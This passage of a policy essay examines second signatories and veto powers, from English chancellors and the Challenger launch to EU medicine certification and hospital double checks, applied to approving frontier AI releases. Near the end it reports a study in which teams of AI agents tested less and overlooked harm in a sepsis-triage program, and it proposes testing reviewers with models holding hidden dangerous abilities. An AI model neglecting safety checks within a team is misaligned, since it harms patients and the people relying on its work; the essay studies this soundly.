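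In his answer to the House of Lords, Somers said the king's letter was warrant enough. He had asked for a formal warrant only because the letter dealt with other matters and he could not show it without the king's permission. Keeping the records was another officer's job. He believed he had done his duty by setting out his objections. When a second treaty came before him in 1699, he and others objected to the draft, but the negotiators told them it was too late to change anything. He sealed that ratification too, because the king's warrant obliged him to.

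The chancellor's oath, which the Commons quoted against him, gave this defence some support. He had sworn to prevent harm to the Crown as far as he could and, if he could not, to tell the king so plainly. On that reading, a chancellor who protested and then obeyed had kept his oath.

History of Parliament's *SOMERS, John (1651-1716)* treats the late request for a warrant as perhaps an admission that the sealing was irregular. Somers's explanation is also plausible, because the letter concerned a secret negotiation, but it does not account for his sealing first and asking afterwards. He may have felt that he could not wait, because people expected the king of Spain to die at any moment.

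The trial did not settle the question, because the two Houses quarrelled over procedure and the Commons refused to appear on 17 June 1701. The House of Lords acquitted Somers the same day without hearing any evidence against him. He had already lost his office in April 1700, when he refused to hand over the seals until the king sent an express warrant.

Keeping the seal away from the king did not make its keeper disinterested, as other episodes in Somers's career show. In 1693 a political ally pressed him to hold up the Earl of Bath's commissions as lord lieutenant of Devon and Cornwall, without which the earl could not assemble the militia. Somers sealed them after some delay. He also sealed a commission for Captain Kidd, who was later accused of piracy, while he was one of the backers of Kidd's voyage.

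Parliament tried a different remedy in the Act of Settlement, which became law a few days before the acquittal. One clause would have made privy councillors sign the resolutions they had advised, so that everyone would know whom to blame. Parliament repealed the clause before it took effect.

An AI officer could make Somers's mistake by approving a model before the developer had finished changing it, so the signature would need to identify one exact version.

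### When the king could not sign

George III became seriously ill in late 1788 and by December could not govern. Parliament wanted to make the Prince of Wales regent, with limited powers, but a bill needed royal assent to become law, and the king was too ill to give it.

William Pitt's government proposed to use the Great Seal in the king's place. The two Houses would authorise the Lord Chancellor to seal one commission to open Parliament and later another to assent to the regency bill. The Solicitor General, John Scott, defended the plan in a debate partly reproduced in *Affixing the Great Seal to Letters Patent* (2017). The plan relied on the legal convention that a document under the Great Seal counted as the king's act, even if he knew nothing about it. According to Royal Collection Trust's *1788*, the king's recovery was announced only days before the regency was due to begin, and the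 bill lapsed.

When the king's illness returned in 1810, Parliament carried out the plan. John Scott, by then Lord Eldon and Lord Chancellor, sealed letters patent naming commissioners, who gave royal assent to the Regency Act on 5 February 1811. History Today's *The Regency Period Begins* calls the procedure "an obvious dodge".

During the later debates, according to Hansard, one speaker denied that the seal could stand in for royal authority. He argued that if Parliament meant to use it that way, its keeper should be free to agree or refuse. The objection was a good one, because for centuries the keeper's defence had been that he acted on the king's warrant. Now he was to act on the instructions of two Houses that had no power to issue a warrant, apparently with no choice in the matter.

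The government replied, on practical grounds, that the country needed someone who could lawfully govern and that the king could not appoint him. But the episode shows a weakness in custody, which stops a signer from acting alone but leaves the keeper able to use the seal without the signer. The seal on the wax in 1811 looked the same as it would have on a document the king had ordered. The Regency Act 1937 later provided a standing procedure, in which at least three of five named people, including the Lord Chancellor, declare that the monarch is incapable.

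### The American seal and Marbury's commission

In 1789 Congress passed a law that gave the Secretary of State custody of the seal of the United States and barred the secretary from putting it on an officer's commission until the President had signed the commission. For most other documents the secretary needs a special warrant from the President. A State Department office now looks after the seal.

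The Supreme Court explained what this custody amounts to in *Marbury v. Madison* (1803). In the last days of his presidency, John Adams signed a commission making William Marbury a justice of the peace. His Secretary of State, John Marshall, sealed it, but nobody delivered it before Thomas Jefferson took office. Jefferson had it withheld, and Marbury asked the Supreme Court to order the new Secretary of State, James Madison, to hand it over. Marshall was by then Chief Justice and wrote the judgment.

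In Marbury v. Madison, Chief Justice Marshall held that the President's signature completed the appointment and that the seal only attested that the signature was genuine. Once the President had signed, the Secretary of State had to seal and record the commission, and even the President could not lawfully tell him to stop. Sealing was therefore a "ministerial" duty, meaning one that left the secretary no discretion. Italy's Constitutional Court reached a similar view of a minister's countersignature on pardons in 2006.

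Marbury still did not get his commission. The Court decided that he was entitled to it, but that the statute that had let him bring his case directly to the Supreme Court was unconstitutional. Madison had no legal right to withhold the commission, but no court ordered him to deliver it. Madison was doing what Jefferson wanted, so this was not a case of a keeper restraining a president.

### The senator without a signature

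In December 2008 federal agents arrested the Governor of Illinois, Rod Blagojevich, partly over allegations that he had tried to sell Barack Obama's Senate seat. He was still governor, and on 30 December he appointed Roland Burris to the seat. The appointment certificate had a space for Jesse White, the Illinois Secretary of State, to sign. White said in a statement reported by ProPublica that he could not in good conscience sign any appointment Blagojevich made to the seat, but he did enter the appointment in the state's register.

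The US Senate turned Burris away on 6 January because his papers had neither White's signature nor the state seal. Burris had already asked the state's highest court to order White to supply both.

In *Burris v. White*, the Illinois Supreme Court rejected Burris's request on 9 January 2009, but its reasoning helped him more than an order might have. State law required White to sign and seal "commissions", which some officers, such as sheriffs and coroners, must have, but no law required one for a temporary senator. White's only ministerial duty was to register the appointment, and he had done that. A signature and seal would only be evidence that the governor had made the appointment, which nobody doubted. The judges added that they could find nothing in the Senate's published rules requiring the signature and seal.

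The only earlier reported refusal the court could find dated from 1825 and concerned a paymaster in the state militia.

Hours after the ruling, Illinois's other senator, Dick Durbin, was still asking for White's signature. The court had pointed out an easier solution, since anyone could pay the usual fee for a certified copy of the register entry, and the copy would carry the state seal. White supplied one, the Senate accepted it, and Burris took his seat on 15 January.

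White's signature had no legal effect on the appointment, but withholding it kept Burris out of the Senate for more than a week. This was because the Senate, which had its own reasons for not wanting the appointment, insisted on seeing the signature.

### How the keepers fare on the four tests

| Test | English chancellors, 1679–1701 | US Secretary of State after *Marbury* | Jesse White, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
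| May the keeper refuse? | He could object, but Finch and Somers both said that they had to give way | No, once the President has signed a commission | Yes, because no law required him to sign |
| Does a refusal bind? | No; the king could send for the seal or dismiss its keeper | No, though Madison kept the paper | No, though the Senate waited |
| Does the keeper see the evidence independently? | Usually he saw only the warrant and the document | He needs only the signature | The criminal allegations were public |
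| Can the act take effect without the seal? | Not normally | Yes, the signature completes the appointment | Yes under state law |

The English chancellor did best on the last test. Important royal grants needed the Great Seal, so a chancellor could have caused real trouble by locking it away. But the king could dismiss him at any time, while the magistrates who refused a visa for the Messina bridge had much safer jobs. In November 1673 Charles II dismissed the Earl of Shaftesbury, and Finch, his successor, noted that he received the post at six o'clock the same evening.

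The chain of offices was better at exposing a bad act than at preventing one. A regular pardon left entries in several offices, so the Commons committee needed only two days to establish that Danby's pardon had bypassed them. A similar record of who approved an AI model would make an unauthorised release easier to prove. But Danby was still in England when the committee reported, so the Lords could lock him up, whereas nobody could contain model weights that thousands of people had already copied.

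## What happens when a second signatory refuses in medicine, spaceflight or intelligence work?

A refusal is most likely to stop an act when the law requires the signature and nobody more willing can sign instead. In the European Union, a company may not sell a batch of medicine until a Qualified Person has certified it, so a refusal should stop the sale. In January 1986 Allan McDonald, who represented the maker of the space shuttle's booster rockets at the launch site, refused to sign a recommendation to launch *Challenger*. His boss signed it instead, and the shuttle broke apart the next morning, killing all seven people aboard. In March 2004 the US Justice Department refused to certify a secret surveillance programme. The President renewed it with another lawyer's signature, then changed it within days, after senior officials prepared to resign.

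Seal keepers mostly checked whether a document was genuine and had gone through the proper channels. The signatories in these cases had to judge whether something was safe or lawful, which is closer to what an AI officer would have to do.

### A signature for every batch of medicine

A Qualified Person is an expert who certifies medicines on a manufacturer's behalf. *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001), the EU's main law on medicines for human use, allows a firm a manufacturing licence only if it has at least one Qualified Person at its disposal. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), part of the EU guide to good manufacturing practice, gives the detailed rules.

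The EU has just replaced the directive. Its successor enters into force on 23 December 2026, but most of the new provisions won't apply until December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from a paediatric research network. The final compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026) keeps the Qualified Person and adds some duties.

For each batch, the Qualified Person certifies in a register that the firm made and tested it as the law and the marketing authorisation require. This licence to sell the medicine fixes its composition and method of manufacture. The register stays available to inspectors for at least five years.

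Qualified Persons normally need a university degree in pharmacy, medicine, chemistry, biology or a related subject, and two years of practical experience testing medicines. A longer degree reduces the experience required to a year or six months. PharmTech's *The Role of the Qualified Person in European Pharmaceutical Regulations* explains that the national authority must also register or approve them.

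The evidence is mainly the firm's own papers, such as production records, laboratory results and reports on anything that went wrong. Annex 16 lists a few points that the Qualified Person must ensure personally. *The new Annex 16 is coming into Force*, a summary for the industry, lists 21 further responsibilities, including checks on starting materials. The Qualified Person may delegate that work and rely on the firm's quality system, but needs "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded".

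The rules are stricter for imports. A batch from outside the EU normally has to be fully analysed within the EU, so the Qualified Person sees results that the foreign factory did not produce. The EU waives this only where it has a suitable agreement with the exporting country.

Much of the Qualified Person's judgement rests on fixed limits. For example, the amount of active substance in a finished medicine must normally be within 5% of the stated amount at the time of manufacture. Annex 16 also leaves the Qualified Person some discretion to certify a batch after something unexpected happened during production, if there has been a proper investigation and the product still meets its registered specifications.

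### Who pays the Qualified Person?

The manufacturer chooses and pays the Qualified Person, who may be an employee or a contractor. The new text makes Qualified Persons responsible for their duties "without prejudice to their relationship with" the manufacturer, which leaves that relationship unchanged. Its articles on the role do not protect a Qualified Person from dismissal for refusing a batch, although national employment law may. An individual who holds a manufacturing licence and has the right qualifications may also act as the firm's Qualified Person, so the same person can give both signatures.

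EU law tries to counter this pressure by exposing the Qualified Person to personal penalties. Under *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council*, a member state may suspend a Qualified Person as soon as it opens proceedings for neglect of duty. The new text extends a suspension to all the manufacturing authorisations concerned, so someone who certifies for several firms could lose all that work at once. Other penalties depend on national law. The company that holds the marketing authorisation remains responsible for the medicine overall, while the Qualified Person answers for each batch.

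This exposure usefully encourages caution, because a Qualified Person who certifies a bad batch risks their career but probably breaks no legal duty by refusing a sound one. Refusing a sound batch still costs the employer money, though. The employer can punish a Qualified Person for being cautious, and a regulator may never hear of it.

A limited search found no published figures on how many batches Qualified Persons refuse, and no enforcement case against one for certifying a bad batch. The lack of figures is unsurprising, because a refusal happens inside the firm before the batch reaches the market, and the firm can destroy the batch without announcing it. The case for this system therefore rests more on its design than on measured results.

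The design is strong on the four tests. The Qualified Person may refuse to certify a batch, and must refuse if it does not comply. The refusal binds the firm, which cannot lawfully sell an uncertified batch. Most of the evidence comes from the manufacturer, but the Qualified Person, as an insider, has better access to it than most outside inspectors would.

Uncertified tablets would work as well as certified ones, just as model weights run without anyone's approval. But others in the medicine supply chain help enforce the rule. Wholesalers may buy only from licensed suppliers, must keep records that often include batch numbers, and must have a recall plan. If a firm shipped an uncertified batch, the authorities could trace it and recover much of it.

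The weak point is that the new text does not stop a firm with several Qualified Persons from asking a second to certify what the first has refused. But the second needs the same qualifications, signs the same kind of register and risks the same suspension. By contrast, the man whose signature NASA accepted before the 1986 Challenger launch had different incentives from the man who had refused.

### The night before the Challenger launch

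Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's solid rocket boosters in Utah, under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Rubber rings called O-rings sealed the joints between the booster segments. If a seal failed, hot gas could escape and destroy the shuttle. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, reconstructed how NASA came to launch Challenger despite warnings about the O-rings.

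NASA already required contractors to certify their equipment in writing and managers at successively higher levels to endorse the certification. Joe Kilminster, a Thiokol vice president, signed the boosters' certificate on 9 January 1986. On 15 January, he and Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, signed a further endorsement. The O-ring problem appeared in neither document, nor in the several inches of other paperwork for the flight.

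Mulloy had imposed a formal constraint on launches in July 1985 because of damage to the seals. He could also waive it himself, and he did so for six flights in a row without the knowledge of the senior officials who approved launches.

On 27 January forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time the next morning. Thiokol's engineers met that afternoon and were worried, because cold makes rubber stiffer and slower to seal. McDonald, who directed the booster motor project and was at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida for the launch, asked for a conference call. He also told colleagues in Utah that engineers rather than programme managers should make the decision.

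On the call, Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch either. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation, but that he would not launch over the contractor's objection.

At about ten o'clock that evening, Thiokol had something close to a veto. Kilminster asked for five minutes to confer privately, but the break lasted about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior executive in the room, called for a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat. Lund changed his position, and Kilminster returned to the call and recommended launching.

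Hardy asked for that in writing. Kilminster signed a fax in Utah and sent it at about 11:45 p.m. McDonald, who was in Florida and had kept arguing against the launch, collected it from the machine and carried it to a colleague's office.

### How NASA got round McDonald's refusal

The records leave some doubt about how much McDonald's famous refusal to sign mattered formally. Mulloy testified that he knew of no request for McDonald's signature, and that one would have been unusual because Kilminster signed all the flight readiness papers. But McDonald did have authority at Kennedy. He told the Commission that he and Kilminster, his immediate supervisor, took turns speaking for Thiokol when NASA polled contractors before a launch.

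On either account, McDonald's refusal failed because NASA wanted a signature from Thiokol, and he was not the only person who could sign. Kilminster outranked him and was in Utah with the executives who had just reversed the recommendation. Hardy's words suggest that NASA would have postponed the launch if Kilminster had also refused.

So McDonald could refuse, but he could not bind his company. He was well placed to judge the evidence because he had long experience with rockets and had the engineers' charts in front of him. No law made a launch void without his signature or the fax. The formal certificate was nearly three weeks old, and Mulloy thought there was no rule on joint temperature to waive.

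McDonald was also less forceful on the call than in the room. Before the break he asked Kilminster to consider Hardy's point that a second O-ring might seal the joint if the first failed, and Hardy took this as support for launching. When a Marshall manager later asked whether anyone on the line disagreed with the recommendation, nobody answered. After the call, McDonald repeated his objections and also cited ice on the launch pad and bad weather for the recovery ships. NASA officials told him it was not his concern and that they would pass his points on as advice.

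The burden of proof had also shifted. In ordinary reviews Thiokol had to show that its rocket was ready, but that evening its managers felt they had to show it would fail. Lund told the Commission, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." The engineers could not prove this because they had little data on cold seals, and five cold or damaged seals might hold before a sixth failed. By contrast, a Qualified Person can refuse a batch because the firm has not shown that the batch complies.

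Kilminster's signature then helped hide the dispute. At about five the next morning, William Lucas, Marshall's director, heard that some people at Thiokol had raised a concern and that the parties had resolved it. Someone showed him the fax. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* reported from the hearings that he relied on the signed document. He did not pass this on to the officials in charge of the launch, and neither Mulloy nor his manager told them about the argument over the O-rings.

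The launch director, Gene Thomas, later testified that he would not have launched if he had known of the 53-degree recommendation. Officials had an incentive to say this after the disaster, but the Commission also thought that a clear account of the engineers' views would probably have stopped the launch. It concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer".

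### The Justice Department's refusal in March 2004

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect communications without the court orders that US law normally required. He renewed the authorisation every few weeks, and each time the Attorney General, John Ashcroft, certified it "as to form and legality", which resembles an Italian visa. The *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), by the inspectors general (internal watchdogs) of five agencies, describes how that arrangement broke down.

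For more than two years, the certificate was based on little scrutiny of the programme. Ashcroft approved the first authorisation on the day he learned of the programme, according to a passage of the report reproduced in emptywheel's *When and to What Degree Was John Ashcroft Read into the Illegal* (2009). Only two other people in the Justice Department knew about it in the early years, and one of them, John Yoo, wrote the legal opinions. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush-era surveillance went beyond wiretaps* reported that the inspectors general found Ashcroft had acted on a "misimpression" of what the NSA was doing.

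This changed after Jack Goldsmith took over the department's Office of Legal Counsel in October 2003. He and his colleague Patrick Philbin concluded that Yoo's opinions did not accurately describe some of the activities and could not support them. They persuaded James Comey, the new Deputy Attorney General. Ashcroft agreed in early March 2004, then went into hospital with a severe illness, which left Comey as acting Attorney General. The existing authorisation was due to expire on 11 March.

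Comey refused to certify a renewal. At a White House meeting on 9 March, Vice President Dick Cheney suggested that the President might have to go ahead without the Justice Department. FBI director Robert Mueller replied that the bureau would then have to review whether it could lawfully take part.

The next day the White House looked for approval elsewhere. Officials met leaders of Congress, and Alberto Gonzales, the White House Counsel, later testified that the leaders' consensus had been to continue. Three of the leaders denied this, according to *IGs' report on President Bush's warrantless surveillance program*, from Nancy Pelosi's office. That evening Gonzales and Andrew Card, the President's chief of staff, took the authorisation to Ashcroft's hospital room. Comey had hurried there ahead of them. Ashcroft set out his legal objections from his bed and told Gonzales and Card that Comey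 was exercising the powers of Attorney General.

On 11 March the President renewed the programme anyway, and Gonzales certified its legality. No statute required the Attorney General's signature on this kind of authorisation, so the renewal took effect and the NSA continued the programme. At that point the refusal had achieved no more than McDonald's refusal had.

Comey drafted a letter of resignation. Goldsmith, Philbin, Mueller and others were also ready to leave. On 12 March the President spoke separately to Comey and to Mueller, who said he would have to resign if the White House ordered the FBI to continue without the department's approval. The President told Mueller to work with Comey on a solution. On 17 March the President decided to change some of the disputed activities and stop others.

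The prospect of losing much of the Justice Department's leadership and the director of the FBI in an election year probably changed the President's mind. Mueller's threat to leave also mattered for a practical reason, because the FBI investigated the programme's leads. The President may have been responding partly to the legal argument, which he had perhaps not heard in full before, but the White House had known of the objection for days and had renewed the programme anyway.

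The refusal did not end the surveillance. One of the main disputed activities was the bulk collection of internet metadata, such as records of who emailed whom. In 2004 the government moved this collection under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which requires approval from a special court, and the collection stopped only in 2011, according to The Black Vault's *Department of Justice collection activities authorized by President George W Bush*. The government moved the collection of telephone records under the same law in 2006, and the collection of the content of communications in 2007. As with the Englaro decree in Italy, the government had to take a different legal route, but here it succeeded.

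Comey could refuse to sign the certificate, but his refusal did not legally stop the President from acting without it. The biggest difference between Comey and Ashcroft was their access to evidence. The office had the same powers in 2001 and 2004, but the officials who refused in 2004 knew what they were being asked to certify.

### Who else may sign?

Some substitution is unavoidable, because officers fall ill, take leave and resign. Comey was standing in for Ashcroft when Gonzales and Card went to the hospital to bypass him by asking Ashcroft to sign. Ashcroft sent them away, but a weaker patient might have signed, and the President would then have had both a certificate and a refusal from the same office. A rule on second signatures therefore needs to specify who holds the power at any given moment.

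Replacing a signatory does more harm when the reason is that they refused to sign. Kilminster answered to the executives who wanted to please NASA, and Gonzales worked for the President whose act he certified. Charles II made a similar substitution in 1679 to get Danby's pardon sealed. Each replacement was less independent than the person who had objected. A second Qualified Person, by contrast, would have much the same duties and risks as the first.

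The next official should also learn of the refusal. Lucas saw a fax with the company's final position, but Kilminster's signature on it did not show that McDonald and most of the engineers still objected. If Thiokol had been required to attach their written objections, Lucas could not have treated the matter as settled so easily. Attaching them would have taken a few minutes, and McDonald would not have needed a veto.

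Threats to resign are a poor substitute for a legal power to refuse. Comey's threat worked because several senior people were willing to leave together and the President would have had to explain their departure. McDonald could only warn his colleagues that he would not want to defend the launch before a board of inquiry. A Qualified Person does not need to threaten anyone, because the firm cannot release a batch without their certificate.

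An AI developer would have the same reason to look for an officer more willing to sign. If several officers could approve a model, the developer might withdraw an application after a refusal and send it to another officer, perhaps slightly reworded. To prevent this, legislators could make each refusal apply to the model itself, require new evidence before anyone reconsidered it, and let a deputy act only when the officer was absent.

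Such a rule would also make an officer's mistakes harder to correct, so the developer would need somewhere to appeal. Italy's registration with reservation is a workable model, because the government can override the Court of Auditors in most cases but cannot present the result as an ordinary approval.

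## How many errors does a second checker catch?

Nobody has a reliable general figure, and the best measurements, from hospitals, suggest that a routine second check often catches very little. Two people working separately should catch many more errors than one, but in practice the second person usually hears the first person's answer before checking it, and each may take less care because the other is there. A second signatory who misses the problem will sign. Allan McDonald and James Comey refused because they already knew what was wrong.

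### Double checks on hospital wards

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review by Koyama and colleagues, covers thirteen studies of this practice. The reviewers rated only three as good. One of these linked double-checking to fewer errors, one showed no significant difference, and the third measured only how often nurses did the check. None of the thirteen measured harm to patients.

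The largest trial covered 129,234 doses on three wards of an Australian geriatric unit. One ward always used two nurses, while the others switched between one and two. Nurses made 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses when they checked alone and 2.12 when they checked in pairs, a drop of about 29%. But errors fell on every ward as the trial went on, and the researchers relied on voluntary reports for some kinds of error. In an American trial of 5,238 insulin injections, the apparent benefit of a second check was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the same nurses giving many of the injections.

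In a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, researchers planted errors to measure detection directly. A third of the pairs told to double-check noticed a wrong dose, compared with 9% of those told to single-check. All the double-checking pairs noticed a wrong drug, compared with 54% of the single-checking pairs. However, the double-checking pairs handled insulin and the single-checking pairs handled a sedative, and nurses may be more careful with insulin anyway.

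In 2016 observers at a children's hospital in Sydney followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared each dose with the patient's records. Among the 3,563 doses for which hospital policy required a double check, there were 72 errors per 100 doses with the check and 71 without. The rates are high because the researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. Only 231 of these doses lacked a complete check, so the comparison is imprecise, and double-checking might have cut the odds of an error by up to about a third. The checks took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average and cost the hospital an estimated A$2.7 million a year.

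Double-checking looked better where it was optional. Nurses chose to double-check 416 of the other 1,577 doses, and the error rate was 29 per 100 with the check and 37 without. Less experienced nurses asked for a check more often, perhaps because they were unsure. The researchers adjusted for thirteen factors, but a nurse who asks for a check may also take more care in ways nobody recorded.

### Independent and primed checks

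In an independent check, the second nurse verifies the drug and dose without first hearing what the other nurse concluded. In a primed check, the first nurse says what the answer should be, and the second tends to look for confirmation. The Sydney hospital's policy required independent checks and explained them step by step, but nurses did only 36 of them, or 1% of the doses that needed one. They did primed checks for 92.5%. The Sydney figures therefore show little benefit from mandatory primed checks, but include too few independent checks to tell whether those work.

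The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a patient-safety organisation, agreed in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously* that good studies of independent checks were scarce, but argued that hospitals should not give up the checks for that reason. This is reasonable, but getting busy people to do the checks properly remains a problem. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, reviewed fourteen studies and found that nurses skipped checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse or a belief that the risk was low. Junior nurses may also hesitate to correct senior ones.

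Checks that do take place can be superficial. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a training simulation, participants typically performed one of the seven items on a double-check list. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that a double check could still have stopped. All 29 reached the simulated patient, including 14 where the nurses had checked the faulty step and passed it.

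An AI officer who read the developer's safety report first would be doing a primed check, as would a Qualified Person who started with the factory's conclusions. The check would be closer to independent if the officer ran some tests before reading the report.

### What two reviewers would miss

Suppose a developer may release a model only if two reviewers approve it, and each of them wrongly approves 20% of dangerous releases. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. Reviewers who read the same documents will tend to make the same mistakes, and the correlation *r* measures how strongly. It is 0 when one reviewer's mistake reveals nothing about the other's, and 1 when both miss exactly the same releases. If the reviewers' miss rates are *a* and *b*, the share of dangerous releases that pass both is:

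*ab* + *r* × √(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*))

If each reviewer misses 20% of dangerous releases and their mistakes are independent, 4% of dangerous releases pass both. If their mistakes overlap, the covariance is added to that share. With a correlation of 0.5, the total is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%. The second reviewer then misses 60% of the dangerous releases that the first has let through, instead of 20%.

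| Miss rates of the two reviewers | Correlation | Dangerous releases that pass both |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 20% | 0 | 4% |
| 20% and 20% | 0.5 | 12% |
| 30% and 20% | 0.5 | about 15% |
| 30% and 30% | 0.5 | 19.5% |

In the third row, the first reviewer checks less carefully, knowing that someone else will look. In the last row, both reviewers check less carefully, and together they catch barely more errors than one careful reviewer, who would miss 20%.

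A second reviewer also blocks more safe releases. If each reviewer independently refuses 10% of safe releases, both approve 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and 19% are held up. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 proposed releases are dangerous. Adding the second reviewer would then stop 1.6 more dangerous releases on average and hold up 89 more safe ones. Both numbers would halve if the two reviewers' mistakes had a correlation of 0.5, for dangerous and safe releases alike.

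### Why two people may take less care than one

People tend to do less when they share a duty with others, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. It helps explain why a bystander in a crowd may not step in during an emergency. People also look to each other for signs of trouble, so a group can stay calm because nobody in it seems worried. This may be partly why, the night before the Challenger launch, nobody answered when a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed.

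The political scientist Scott Sagan applied the idea to nuclear security in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After 11 September 2001, American officials wanted more guards at nuclear sites, and Sagan warned that this could make the sites less safe. Guards might shirk because they expected colleagues to act. Each new guard might be working for the attackers, and managers who felt safer might take more risks.

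*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) examined the model Sagan used to illustrate shirking. In that model, one guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards otherwise act independently, two are 84% effective together, three about 83%, five 56% and six 0%. Bunn showed that effectiveness does not collapse under milder assumptions, and pointed out that nobody had published data on how strong the effect is. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008), a later simulation study, supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, but its simulation was built on his hypotheses and could not supply the missing data.

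Even in Sagan's pessimistic version, the second guard helps. This is mildly encouraging for a rule that adds one officer, but less so if a developer already has several layers of internal review. More than 100 people had reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft before it crashed in 2004, apparently because switches had been installed upside down. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspected that the number of reviewers was part of the problem, but he had no direct evidence.

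Shared duties have failed in practice. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan describe how US Army officers gave positive evaluations to Nidal Hasan, a psychiatrist who had openly defended suicide bombers, when he was about to transfer to Fort Hood and become someone else's responsibility. He killed thirteen people there in 2009. A single threat can also defeat a rule that two people must act together. The Northern Bank in Northern Ireland required two managers to open its vault. In 2004 thieves kidnapped the families of two managers, forced the managers to help and took £26 million.

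### When one official can persuade the other

Anti-corruption bodies often recommend the "four eyes principle", which requires two people to approve a decision. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested it on 192 participants in Munich. In each of ten rounds, a participant playing a client could send money to one playing an official, who could then return a favour. The favour was worth more to the client than it cost the official, but it took a larger sum from other participants or from a donation to charity.

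In some groups, two officials decided together. If they disagreed twice, they had a minute to exchange messages, and if they still disagreed, the honest choice took effect. Either official could therefore block a corrupt deal. Yet corrupt deals succeeded 42% of the time when the officials split the bribe and 47% when each received the full amount, compared with 25% when one official decided alone.

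If each official had independently accepted a quarter of the deals, only about 6% would have succeeded. Even if their decisions had matched perfectly, no more than 25% would have succeeded, so working together must have changed what the officials were willing to do. When they disagreed at first, they settled on the corrupt choice in 53% of cases with a split bribe and 73% with full bribes. Their messages were mostly about how to earn more, and few mentioned the people who would lose.

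The officials in this game shared the proceeds, worked with the same partner throughout and played for small sums. An officer who gained nothing from a release would have less reason to give in. The effect may also depend on who has to agree. In *Do two bribe less than one?*, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) put the second person on the briber's side. This made no difference to bribes in a single round but reduced them when the game was repeated.

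### Responsibility in teams of AI agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in teams of AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. In one test, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs under $1,000 per patient, but meeting both targets was impossible with the data provided. The researchers compared one agent working alone with a team of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, and ran each set-up about 30 times.

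With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap varied widely between models and tasks. On a test that involved recommending news articles, the same model's team scored only 3 points lower. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice harm or try to fix it. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but less of the gap on the news task.

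The researchers also tried requiring a reviewer to approve each piece of work, much like a countersignature. This did not reliably close the gap, even when they told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, a programmer who was responsible for the whole system and could change any file.

This is only weak evidence about human officers. Every agent ran on one of Anthropic's Claude models, and the researchers chose tasks that forced a choice between safety and cost. Agents may stick to their assigned jobs because they were trained to follow instructions closely, whereas a human reviewer may keep quiet to please a boss. The safety lead could also repair the program, while a countersigning officer could only refuse it.

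A further test more closely resembled the officer's position. Agents wrote consulting proposals, and an ethics lead outside the normal chain of delegation had authority over the team. With Claude Opus 4.1, the team's proposals scored higher on ethics than a single agent's, although another Claude model did the scoring. If the finding carries over to people, legislators should make the officer answerable for the safety of the whole release, not just for checking documents.

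### Rare decisions with high stakes

Nurses give thousands of doses, and a researcher can compare each one with the prescription. Developers release far fewer frontier models, and it may take months to learn whether one was dangerous. Nobody has measured the miss rates or the correlation for release decisions, so the 20% and the 0.5 in the example are only illustrations.

The hospital results may understate what an AI officer could achieve. An officer would have far longer than six minutes, and one prevented disaster could justify years of checks that find nothing. Koyama and colleagues acknowledge that double-checking may prevent rare catastrophic errors that the studies they reviewed could not detect.

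Other differences make the officer's task harder. A nurse's mistake is usually an accident, but a developer that wants approval may choose evidence that hides a problem from both reviewers. An officer who has approved every release for years may also stop expecting a bad one. Bunn described the same complacency in people who guard against events that almost never happen.

For nuclear sites, Bunn proposed collecting data from mock attacks. Regulators could similarly test reviewers of AI releases by giving them a mix of ordinary models and models with deliberately hidden dangerous abilities. If the reviewers worked separately, the results would show how often each missed a dangerous model and how often both missed the same one. The estimates would still be rough, since a reviewer who missed 10 of 50 planted models could have a true miss rate from about 11% to 33%. Guards also know when they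 are in a drill, and reviewers who suspected a test might look harder than they would at a real release.

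## Who can stop the release of a frontier AI model today?

Usually only the developer can stop a release. No official in the United States has a general power to block one. The closest American equivalent of a second signatory is a committee of directors at OpenAI's nonprofit parent. The committee can halt a release that the company's managers want. The European Commission can make a developer withdraw a model from the EU market, though probably only after people have started using it. China requires many AI services to pass an official review before they open to the public, but the review is mostly about political and other unwanted content.

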